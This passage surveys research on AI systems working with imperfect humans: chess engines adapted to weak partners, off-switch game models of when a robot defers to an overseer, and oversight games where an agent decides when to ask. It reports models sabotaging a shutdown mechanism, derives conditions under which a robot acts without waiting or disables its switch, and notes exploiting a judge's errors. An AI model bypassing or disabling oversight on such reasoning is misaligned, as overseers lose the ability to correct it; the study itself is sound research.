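*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of strong play through a weak partner. In its experiments, teams of two programs played each other in two formats. In the tag-team format, a fair coin flip before every move determines whether the engine or its weak partner makes it, and they can't consult. In hand-and-brain chess, the engine is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The partner is the "hand" and chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often picks slightly worse moves because they suit a weaker hand.

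The weak partner was Maia, a neural network that predicts a person's move without calculating ahead. According to Maia Chess, each of the nine original versions learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band. Hamade and colleagues mostly used the weakest version, which imitates players rated about 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

Maia's developers wanted a chess program that made the same mistakes as people, which a weakened engine doesn't do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that strong versions of the engine Stockfish predicted people's moves better than weak versions did, even for fairly weak players. Maia matches people's moves up to 53% of the time, compared with about 38% for Stockfish (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*).

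The standard engine was a small version of Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any person. In every match, Leela and one copy of Maia played against another copy of Maia and an engine adapted to it.

Hamade and colleagues built three adapted engines. The tree engine searches through future moves using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it chooses moves suited to a game in which everyone plays like Maia. The look-ahead engine uses models of the other players. In the tag-team format, it averages the estimated chance of winning over the four possible results of the next two coin flips and picks the move with the highest average. In hand-and-brain chess, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece. The retrained engine starts as Leela and learns from 10,000 games between Leela–Maia teams in the relevant format.

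The table shows each engine's share of wins against Leela, with a draw counting as half. In the last row, Maia replaces the engine, and its partner is a second copy of Maia.

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, without partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
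| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three adapted engines beat Leela in both team formats but lost to it heavily in ordinary chess, so their success can't come from being stronger players. Being weaker, and so more like the partner, doesn't explain it either, because Maia is as similar to its partner as an engine can be and did far worse than Leela in the same role.

A stronger engine does not necessarily make a stronger team in these formats. The general bound for zero-sum games provides almost no guarantee here, because the chance that the coin gives the engine all of its team's moves in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion.

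### Helping one partner and tricking the other

Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the look-ahead engine's own moves lowered its team's chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than the 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its partner's moves lowered that chance by only 3.37 points on average, 0.84 less than the 4.21 for the Maia paired with Leela.

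Part of this difference came from helping the partner. To measure this help, Hamade and colleagues compared the moves Maia made after its engine had played the team's previous move with those it made after playing the previous move itself. The look-ahead engine reduced Maia's loss by 1.88 points when Leela had moved in between, and by 0.61 when Leela's partner had. Leela reduced its own partner's loss by 0.12 and 0.30 points in the corresponding cases.

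The look-ahead engine also led the opposing Maia into mistakes. That Maia lost 1.38 points more when it moved just after the look-ahead engine than just after the engine's partner. Leela's moves had no such effect on the other team.

Hamade and colleagues then tested two versions of the look-ahead engine, one designed only to trick the opposing Maia and the other only to help its own. Against Leela, the tricking version won 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the original. They suspect that tricking is easier because the target moves next, whereas an opponent always moves before the engine's partner can.

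The other two engines had smaller immediate effects. The tree engine helped its partner and tricked the opposing Maia, while the retrained engine tricked the opposing Maia slightly but gave its partner no clear help. Both also benefited from earlier choices, as their partners did better than the opposing Maia even when neither engine had made either of the last two moves. The look-ahead engine had no such longer-term benefit, perhaps because it plans only two moves ahead.

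In hand-and-brain chess, the tree engine had the best results even though its advice made the moves of its partner, Maia, slightly worse. Maia lost 0.22 points more per move than it would have by choosing freely, but the opponents' mistakes outweighed this loss. When the tree engine's advice led Maia to switch to the engine's chosen move, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela.

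A chess engine can use the same model of human error to help a partner or trick an opponent. If it predicts that a player will overlook a threat, it has a reason to avoid the position when the player is its partner and to aim for it when the player is its opponent. The engine's goal determines how it uses the model, and in these games it had a reason to do both. An AI debater could use a model of its judge's errors to win with a bad argument.

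### When the partner model is wrong

In the main tests, the engines' model of their partner was exactly right. Hamade and colleagues also built engines for a Maia that imitates players rated about 1900, and then swapped the partners.

| Format and engine | Built for 1100, played with 1900 | Built for 1900, played with 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag team: tree | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Tag team: look-ahead | 53.0% | 55.0% |
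| Tag team: retrained | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Hand and brain: tree | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Hand and brain: look-ahead | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Hand and brain: retrained | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Engines built for stronger players than those in the game still beat Leela, though some only narrowly. Half of those built for weaker players lost to it. Hamade and colleagues suggest that an engine built for weak players makes worse moves to set traps, which leaves it in a worse position when stronger players don't fall for them, while an engine built for stronger players only misses some chances.

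An engine can help a particular partner even with only a rough model of how that partner plays. Hamade and colleagues paired the look-ahead engine with 23 programs that each imitated a particular Lichess player, but gave the engine only the general Maia model with the nearest rating. The engine clearly beat Leela when paired with 18 of the 23 programs, and its median win share was 53.3%. For two other players, they also built engines that used the exact model of the partner, which raised the win share from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other.

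A look-ahead engine built for one partner can do worse with another of about the same strength. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100 version of Maia. The engines built for each of these partners beat Leela when paired with the partner they were built for. When the partners were swapped, the engine built for Maia won only 44% against Leela, and the one built for the weakened Stockfish won 43.5%. The two partners lose about equally often but make different mistakes, so a single measure of precision such as λ would leave out information needed to build the engine.

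Chess expertise can't replace this knowledge either. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated teams in which Maia and a Leela of similar strength each proposed a move, and a manager program chose between them when they disagreed. Against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40%. With a strong Stockfish as manager, the team scored 50% at best, although that manager would have scored 94% playing alone. With a manager trained on the team's results, the team scored 54%, although this manager didn't see the proposed moves.

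Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert manager did worse because it judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. But when one member was much stronger than the other, neither manager did better than the stronger member alone.

### From programs to people

Hamade and colleagues named experiments with human players as the natural next step, but no one seems to have compared adapted and standard engines this way yet. Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), and found only seven that measured whether people and AI systems complement each other. They point out that a person working with a much stronger system has many chances to spoil a good decision and few to improve it. The adapted engines reduce this damage, but their wins over Leela's team don't show that a team with a weak partner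 would beat Leela playing alone.

Newer versions of Maia imitate people more accurately. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves correctly, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test. But *Otter* (2026) reports that all such models predict too few blunders, because serious mistakes are rare in the training games. An engine that relies on such a model may therefore leave its partner in positions that are more dangerous than they seem.

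Fitting a model to one person can also take a lot of data. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that an earlier method needed at least 5,000 of a player's games and often made predictions worse with 1,000. A more recent method needs only about 20 games.

Unlike Maia, whose error pattern is fixed, people also change how they play as they get to know a partner. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 club players play hand-and-brain chess with a version of Maia rated 1500. The players chose their role before each move. After an early move by Maia lost a knight, one player mostly chose to name the piece, to limit the damage Maia could do. Average trust in Maia was only 3 out of 6. People might react the same way to an adapted engine, since a move that suits a weak partner can look like a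 mistake.

There is better evidence that engines can lead human opponents into error. Leela's "odds" bots start without one or more of their pieces, so they need their opponents to make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against players rated 2166 on average. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It won mostly by keeping the positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the bots' search method, which treats the two sides differently, makes Leela much stronger at odds chess.

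Researchers have tested how AI systems adapt to human partners in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The person acts alongside the AI system instead of carrying out its choices, so the game tests coordination more than execution. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), a system that adjusted to its partner's skill scored 22–47% more with people than a rival method. In a 40-person study in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), training with a variety of imperfect partners also helped.

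A system can also learn about its partner during the game. *CooT* (2025) tested such a system with 36 people. Half of them chose it as their favorite partner, and many noticed that it coordinated better as they played. Learning during play removes the need for an exact model of the partner in advance, but the system has to learn from mistakes that can affect the result. That is easier over many short rounds of a kitchen game than in a single chess game, where one blunder can decide the outcome.

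## An off switch held by a person who errs

A chess engine has to accept its partner's moves, but an AI system under human supervision may be able to act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a system would let a person switch it off. The paper calls the system a robot, but it could be any AI system.

The robot can carry out its plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can also tell a human overseer about the plan and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off. The plan is worth U to the overseer, and switching off is worth 0. The overseer knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot tries to maximize the overseer's payoff.

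| | Overseer would allow the plan | Overseer would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot acts** | U | U |
| **Robot waits** | U | 0 |
| **Robot switches itself off** | 0 | 0 |

### Why a robot waits for a perfect overseer

A perfect overseer allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting always gives the larger of U and 0. Acting gives U, and the robot switching itself off gives 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, and so also on average.

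If U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because the overseer stops bad plans, and strictly better than switching off, because the overseer allows good ones. This holds even if the robot is 99.9% sure that its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

The proof requires the overseer's decision to depend on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would give a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and switching off, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

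The result also extends to some games with an opponent. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), an agent defending itself against an adversary does better by asking a perfectly rational human whenever it is unsure which of its moves has the higher payoff.

### How many mistakes the robot tolerates

Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 80% and −20 otherwise. Acting gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for a perfect overseer gives 8, because the overseer stops every bad plan.

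Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting then gives

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

The average payoff from waiting falls by 0.12 for each percentage point of error. The robot still waits as long as the error rate e is no more than one-third, because waiting then yields at least the 4 it would average by acting on its own. Above one-third, the robot acts on its own and the average payoff stays at 4.

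The limit depends heavily on how sure the robot is.

| Chance that the plan is good | Payoff from acting | Payoff from waiting | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2.0% |

A robot that is completely certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a perfect overseer and loses by waiting for an imperfect one, so the guarantee fails for that robot at any error rate above zero.

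### Overseers who are too strict or too lenient

The direction of the mistakes matters as well. Suppose an overseer stops every bad plan but also wrongly stops a share b of the good ones. When the robot is 80% sure its plan is good, waiting gives 8(1 − b), so it will wait for the overseer as long as b is no more than 50%. The robot tolerates more mistakes of this kind because the overseer still prevents all the harm. At 95% confidence, the expected harm is smaller, so the limit falls to 10.5%.

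An overseer with the opposite bias allows every good plan and a share c of the bad ones. Waiting then gives the robot 8 − 4c, which is never less than the 4 it gets from acting. If the overseer approves everything (c = 1), the switch protects no one, and the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting. It still has no reason to disable the switch, but any penalty for asking, however small, would make it act.

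### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an overseer who decides by logit response, so worse mistakes are rarer. In the 80% example, the robot waits for this overseer if the precision λ is at least about 0.053. At that value, the overseer stops 37% of good plans but allows only 26% of bad ones, because a bad plan loses twice as much as a good one gains.

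Their main theorem covers a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π be the probability that the overseer allows a plan, which depends on U, and let π̇ be its slope, meaning how quickly π rises as U rises. Let C be the event that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, this means switching the robot off, and if μ is negative, it means letting the plan go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

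Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C),

where E stands for the average over the robot's belief and Pr for probability. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

The second term is the robot's expected loss if the overseer's interventions were unrelated to the plan's value, in which case each would lose the robot |μ| on average. The first term accounts for the information the interventions carry. It is large if the robot is very uncertain and the overseer's approval depends strongly on the plan's value. For a logit overseer, the probability of approval π has slope λπ(1 − π) in the plan's value, so the first term is small if λ is low or if the overseer gives almost the same answer to every plan.

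The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution, by which the value of waiting, E[πU], equals μE[π] + σ²E[π̇]. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the overseer switches the robot off. If μ is negative, the derivation is the same except that the best alternative is worth 0.

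The next table applies the formula to two robots with the same overseer, whose λ is 0.1. Both robots expect the plan to be worth 4. The first robot's belief has the same mean and standard deviation as the belief in the 80% example.

| | Robot with σ = 12 | Robot with σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of the overseer's information, σ²E[π̇]** | 2.74 | 0.37 |
| **Cost of being overruled, \|μ\|Pr(C)** | 1.69 | 1.62 |
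| **Advantage of waiting, Δ** | 1.05 | −1.25 |

The overseer would overrule the two robots about equally often, but the second robot would learn much less from the overseer, so it acts without waiting. The switch from waiting to acting comes at a σ of about 9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool without an adult. They conclude that it would be irresponsible for the car to offer an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler would have little idea when to press the switch.

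### Robots that learn more and wait less

Most people would accept the formula's result for the toddler, but the same formula applies to a competent adult supervising a robot that keeps learning. Even if the adult's judgment stays the same, the robot tolerates fewer of the adult's mistakes as it becomes more certain, and it eventually stops waiting for the adult's decision.

If the robot's confidence is justified, the overseer benefits when the robot acts without waiting. Suppose the overseer errs 20% of the time and the plan's true chance of being good is 95%. Acting then gives an expected payoff of 8.5, and waiting gives 7.4. But if the robot is overconfident and the true chance is 80%, acting gives 4 and waiting gives 5.6. An overconfident robot is also hard to correct because it acts without waiting for the overseer.

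Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead recommend that the robot represent its uncertainty accurately. In the example, a robot that should be 95% sure but is only 80% sure would wait for the overseer and lose 1.1 on average. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more plans to choose from. A robot that knew nothing about the overseer's preferences couldn't decide which plan to propose.

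They also point out that the model is limited because the robot can learn about U only from the overseer. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of other sources among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. It conjectures that AI systems by default have settled goals and aren't uncertain about them in the way the model requires, though it acknowledges rival views.

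*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the robot in the model is already trying to maximize the human's payoff, and that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, older language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the robot is trying to maximize the human's payoff, and nothing in the experiment ensured that the language models were.

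### When the robot misjudges the overseer

A robot can also be wrong about how often the overseer errs. In the earlier example, where the plan has an 80% chance of being good, a robot that thinks the error rate is 10% when it is really 40% waits and gets 3.2, but it would have got 4 by acting. A robot that thinks the rate is 40% when it is really 10% acts and gets 4, but it would have got 6.8 by waiting. The robot therefore loses 2.8 by trusting the overseer too little in this example, and 0.8 by trusting the overseer too much.

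*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns the human's preferences from them. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. Otherwise the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and the worse the human's orders are, the more it can eventually gain. Bad orders also teach the robot less, so it takes longer to achieve that gain. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

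These results require the robot to have the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues first test what happens if the robot has the wrong λ. One kind of robot uses maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make the human's past orders most likely. If the human chooses by logit response, only the product of λ and the strength of the preferences affects the orders. A robot that assumes half the true λ therefore estimates the preferences to be twice as strong as they are, but it still ranks the actions correctly and takes the same action as it would with the true λ.

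The theoretically best robot lacks this protection. It combines the orders with its prior beliefs about the human, and λ determines how much weight the orders get. A wrong λ can therefore change its actions, so a theoretically inferior method may be safer when the human's precision is unknown.

Leaving out something the human cares about is more dangerous. Suppose a robot taxi believes that passengers care only about travel time. It can take a route of 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and the passenger orders the 30-minute one because it is quiet. A passenger who cared only about time would choose 20 minutes if they liked short trips or 40 if they liked long ones, but never 30, so the taxi treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

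In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders whatever they are, and checks whether any set of preferences would explain each one. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always find such a set. If it often finds none, it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

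### Other patterns of error

Assuming normal beliefs and logit errors makes the theorem easy to state, but neither assumption is necessarily realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the decision to five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the overseer's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

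The robot should act without waiting if the expected loss from the overseer stopping good plans is greater than the expected harm avoided by stopping bad ones. In the 80% example, suppose the overseer stops 30% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. Stopping good plans loses an expected 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4, while stopping bad ones avoids an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 1.6, so the robot acts without waiting.

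The five numbers are enough only if the overseer judges slightly good plans as accurately as very good ones, and likewise for bad plans. Suppose half of the good plans are worth 2 and half are worth 18, for an average of 10, and the overseer allows only those worth 18. The overseer is then right about all the bad plans and 50% of the good ones, so the five-number formula gives 4 for waiting, the same as for acting. But the true payoff from waiting is 0.8 × 0.5 × 18 = 7.2. For overseers who take more care over important decisions, the formula has to weight each mistake by how much it lowers the payoff.

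Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticize Wängberg and co-authors for representing an erring human as someone who tries to minimize their own payoff. This sounds strange, but it doesn't change the robot's calculation, because the human has only two options and every mistake means choosing the worse one. Their more important objection is that the robot in the earlier model never learns what the human wants.

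In one version of the off-switch game, the human first chooses between pairs of options, with some random error in each choice. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much the human values each option. It then proposes something new and can implement it, keep the existing arrangement or let the human decide. Which of these three actions is best depends on both the human and the robot.

| | Robot certain of the human's preferences | Robot uncertain |
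|---|---|---|
| **Human never errs** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| **Human sometimes errs** | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the robot is uncertain enough |

Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 cases in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes deferred, with little difference between the three methods they used. All the robots had the same data, so the first robot's certainty came from its method. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors warn about this overconfidence, and an ordinary neural network that outputs a single estimate would have the same problem.

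A human can also look unreliable without making any mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who must choose between options they can't rank, such as a cheaper product and a more ethical one. These people may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes there is always a right answer will interpret the change as an error and become less willing to defer. Developers often train language models on such forced choices. The paper proposes letting people answer that they can't choose and having the robot learn several separate preferences.

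### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far, we have assumed that the overseer knows everything relevant about the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an AI assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code (made for 1.0) or modern code (made for 2.0), but the human doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff they each get if the code is run. If it isn't run, they each get 0.

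| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the most the two can achieve without talking to each other.

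When the assistant holds legacy code, the human decides wrongly on both systems, refusing on 1.0, where the code would earn 3, and agreeing on 2.0, where it loses 1. The human reasons perfectly from the available facts, but the result for the assistant is the same as if the human always erred.

If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can communicate all of it, at least one optimal pair of strategies has the assistant always wait. If instead the assistant knows everything the human knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits.

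A limited amount of communication can lead to less waiting. The next table adapts one of their examples, with one payoff raised slightly to avoid a tie. The assistant knows the job, the human knows the system, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| **System 2** | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| **System 3** | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
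| **System 4** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can only ask for permission, it does best by always waiting. The human agrees only on system 4, and the average payoff is 2.5. If the assistant can attach one of two labels to a request, it does best by using them to distinguish job 1 from job 2, where mistakes lower the payoff a lot. It has no label left for job 3, so it runs that job without asking, and the average payoff rises to 3.29. With a third label, it can identify every job and go back to always waiting, which raises the average payoff to 3.46.

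Giving the human more information can also reduce waiting. In a variant of the file example with three system versions, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking. An assistant that loses information may also wait less. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that asks a programmer for permission when there are few or some bugs, but not when there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

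In all these examples, bypassing the human raises the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so a designer may still prefer an assistant that waits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a design that makes the assistant wait and preserve the switch even when a different action would yield a higher expected payoff. In the file example, always waiting would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

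Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, so that no expected benefit can outweigh it. The robot then obeys however often the overseer errs, and the overseer bears the consequences of the mistakes. In the 80% example, a robot that always waited for an overseer who was wrong half the time would get 2 on average, instead of the 4 it would get by acting alone.

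## AI agents that choose when to ask a human overseer

The robot in the off-switch game decides once whether to wait for a human. An AI agent that handles someone's email or writes software may face this decision hundreds of times a day, and every request takes some of the overseer's time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of such decisions. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and the agent either plays (carries out the action without asking) or asks. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

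| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | Proposed action goes ahead | Human keeps, replaces or stops the action |

The human can't intervene when the agent plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. Both players try to maximize their total payoff over all steps, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before and γ is slightly below 1.

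### When more autonomy can't hurt the human

The first result applies to potential games, in which one score captures every player's incentives. If one player changes strategy and the others don't, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. Common-payoff games are the simplest case, because the shared payoff can serve as the score.

Players in a potential game can have conflicting interests. The traders' prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, with a score of 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. A trader who defects gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, and the score rises by the same amount. But the other trader loses 3 or 4.

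In every potential game, a player's payoff equals the score plus a remainder that depends only on what the other players do. With two players, this gives

agent's payoff = score + A(human's strategy)

human's payoff = score + H(agent's strategy).

In the prisoner's dilemma, one trader's remainder falls from 3 to −2 when the other defects. Overman and Bayati rule out this kind of harm with their "ask-burden" assumption, which requires that H doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, so being asked can benefit the human only through its effect on the score.

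The local alignment theorem states that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in one situation, the human doesn't lose. The human's strategy stays the same, so A does too, and the agent's gain equals the rise in the score. The human's payoff changes by this rise plus the change in H. Neither is negative, so it can't fall.

If the two players have identical payoffs, both conditions hold, but the theorem adds little because anything good for one player is good for the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version in which the human can only approve an action or shut the agent down. This version requires that asking lowers only the human's payoff and that the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. It therefore excludes agents that value an action more than the human does, which are the main reason to want oversight. The theorem also doesn't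 stop the agent from asking too often.

The human's reliability affects the theorem only through the payoffs. If the overseer often makes bad corrections, asking is worth less to both players, and the agent asks less. The theorem still holds because it compares asking this particular overseer, however unreliable, with acting without asking, but it doesn't establish how safe either choice is.

Overman and Bayati also consider players whose goals differ slightly. Suppose each player's payoff at each step is a shared amount plus a private amount of at most κ in either direction. A switch to playing that benefits the agent can then cost the human at most

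4κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40. If the shared payoff at each step lies between 0 and 1, its total is at most 100, so the bound allows the human to lose up to 40% of the maximum. The bound grows in proportion to κ, but it is too loose to be reassuring. The loss would reach it only if a single choice changed everything that followed and the private goals were opposed at every step.

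### Corrections that are always safe

In the second result, which concerns safety, both players now receive the same payoff, which includes a large penalty for any unsafe action and small deductions for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if some pairs of strategies never lead to an unsafe action, the one with the smallest total deductions is an equilibrium when the players consider only safe alternatives. They also give a formula for a penalty large enough to make the best pair safe without that restriction. The formula doesn't discount later violations, so preventing them may require a larger penalty than it gives.

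The assumption that a perfectly safe pair exists requires the overseer to be reliable. An unsafe action proposed by the AI system goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human corrects it, so the pair can be perfectly safe only if the human's corrections are perfectly safe.

Overman and Bayati tested the model on a grid where an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal. They then put lava in three places along the paths. The simulated human had no information about the goal, and when it intervened, it replaced the agent's move with a random one that avoided the lava. The two players learned separately by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end the players intervened at about 28% of steps.

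If each correction instead leads into lava with probability e, no pair of strategies is perfectly safe, so the guarantee fails for any e above zero. The risk grows with the number of corrections. If e is 1%, a route that needs 100 corrections has a 63% chance of at least one unsafe move.

The incentive to ask changes more gradually. In the grid test, the penalty is 50 for entering lava and 0.2 for asking and overseeing combined. If the proposed move is unsafe with probability r and the overseer's correction is unsafe with probability e, the expected penalty is 50r for playing and 50e + 0.2 for asking. An agent about to step into lava should therefore ask unless e is above 99.6%, while an agent whose move has a 1% risk should ask only if e is below 0.6%. A larger lava penalty would lead the agent to ask whenever a correction was even slightly safer than the proposal, but it would not make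 the corrections safer.

A second test used 144 scenarios for AI assistants. In one, a user asks the assistant to let party guests in through a smart lock but doesn't say when their access should end. Two separately trained versions of a language model played the assistant and the human. After training, the assistant asked and the model playing the human oversaw more than 99% of the time at risky steps and less than 4% at safe ones. By design, asking and overseeing together always prevented the violation. The test therefore shows that two models can learn when to coordinate, but it doesn't measure how often a person would spot the problem.

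### A request the overseer would ignore

Overman and Bayati assume that both players see the same situation. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives each player private information. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf will hold, which the operator can't see. The average payoff from retrieving the item is 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is failing. The robot and the operator want the same result, and asking lowers their payoff by 100.

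The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is failing, so the retrieval has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, compared with 0 for stopping the robot. An operator who treats a request as a routine question will therefore approve it. Because asking would reduce the robot's payoff by 100 and still end in approval, the robot doesn't ask. If the shelf is failing, the robot still goes ahead, for an expected payoff of −840.

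A request can prevent this if both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is failing. The operator then learns of the danger from the request and stops the robot.

| | Sound shelf | Failing shelf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot never asks** | 430 | −840 | 49 |
| **Robot asks if the shelf is failing, operator approves** | 430 | −940 | 19 |
| **Robot asks if the shelf is failing, operator stops it** | 430 | −100 | 271 |

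The robot doesn't know how much the operator minds an accident. In Tong's example, there is a 50% chance that the operator would want the item even from a failing shelf, in which case the request wastes 100. Credible requests still raise the average payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. They are worthwhile if the chance that the operator would stop the robot is above about 12%, regardless of how common failing shelves are.

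False alarms can destroy the credibility of a request. If the robot also asks about a share *a* of the sound shelves, the operator who minds accidents will stop it only if 0.3 × 840 is greater than 0.7 × *a* × 430, which is true when *a* is below about 84%. If only 1% of shelves are failing, the limit drops to about 2%. So when danger is rare, a robot that often asks just in case makes its requests useless, even to an operator who never tires and reasons perfectly.

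The operator may also learn over repeated rounds if the danger persists. In the example, a failing shelf causes a visible accident in 90% of retrievals and a sound one never does, so one accident shows that the shelf is failing. The robot could also start asking before the operator takes requests seriously. Tong models an operator who approves the first request but treats it as a warning from the next round on. Neither process prevents the first dangerous retrieval. Tong leaves open how the robot should best combine them.

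### How well people check requests

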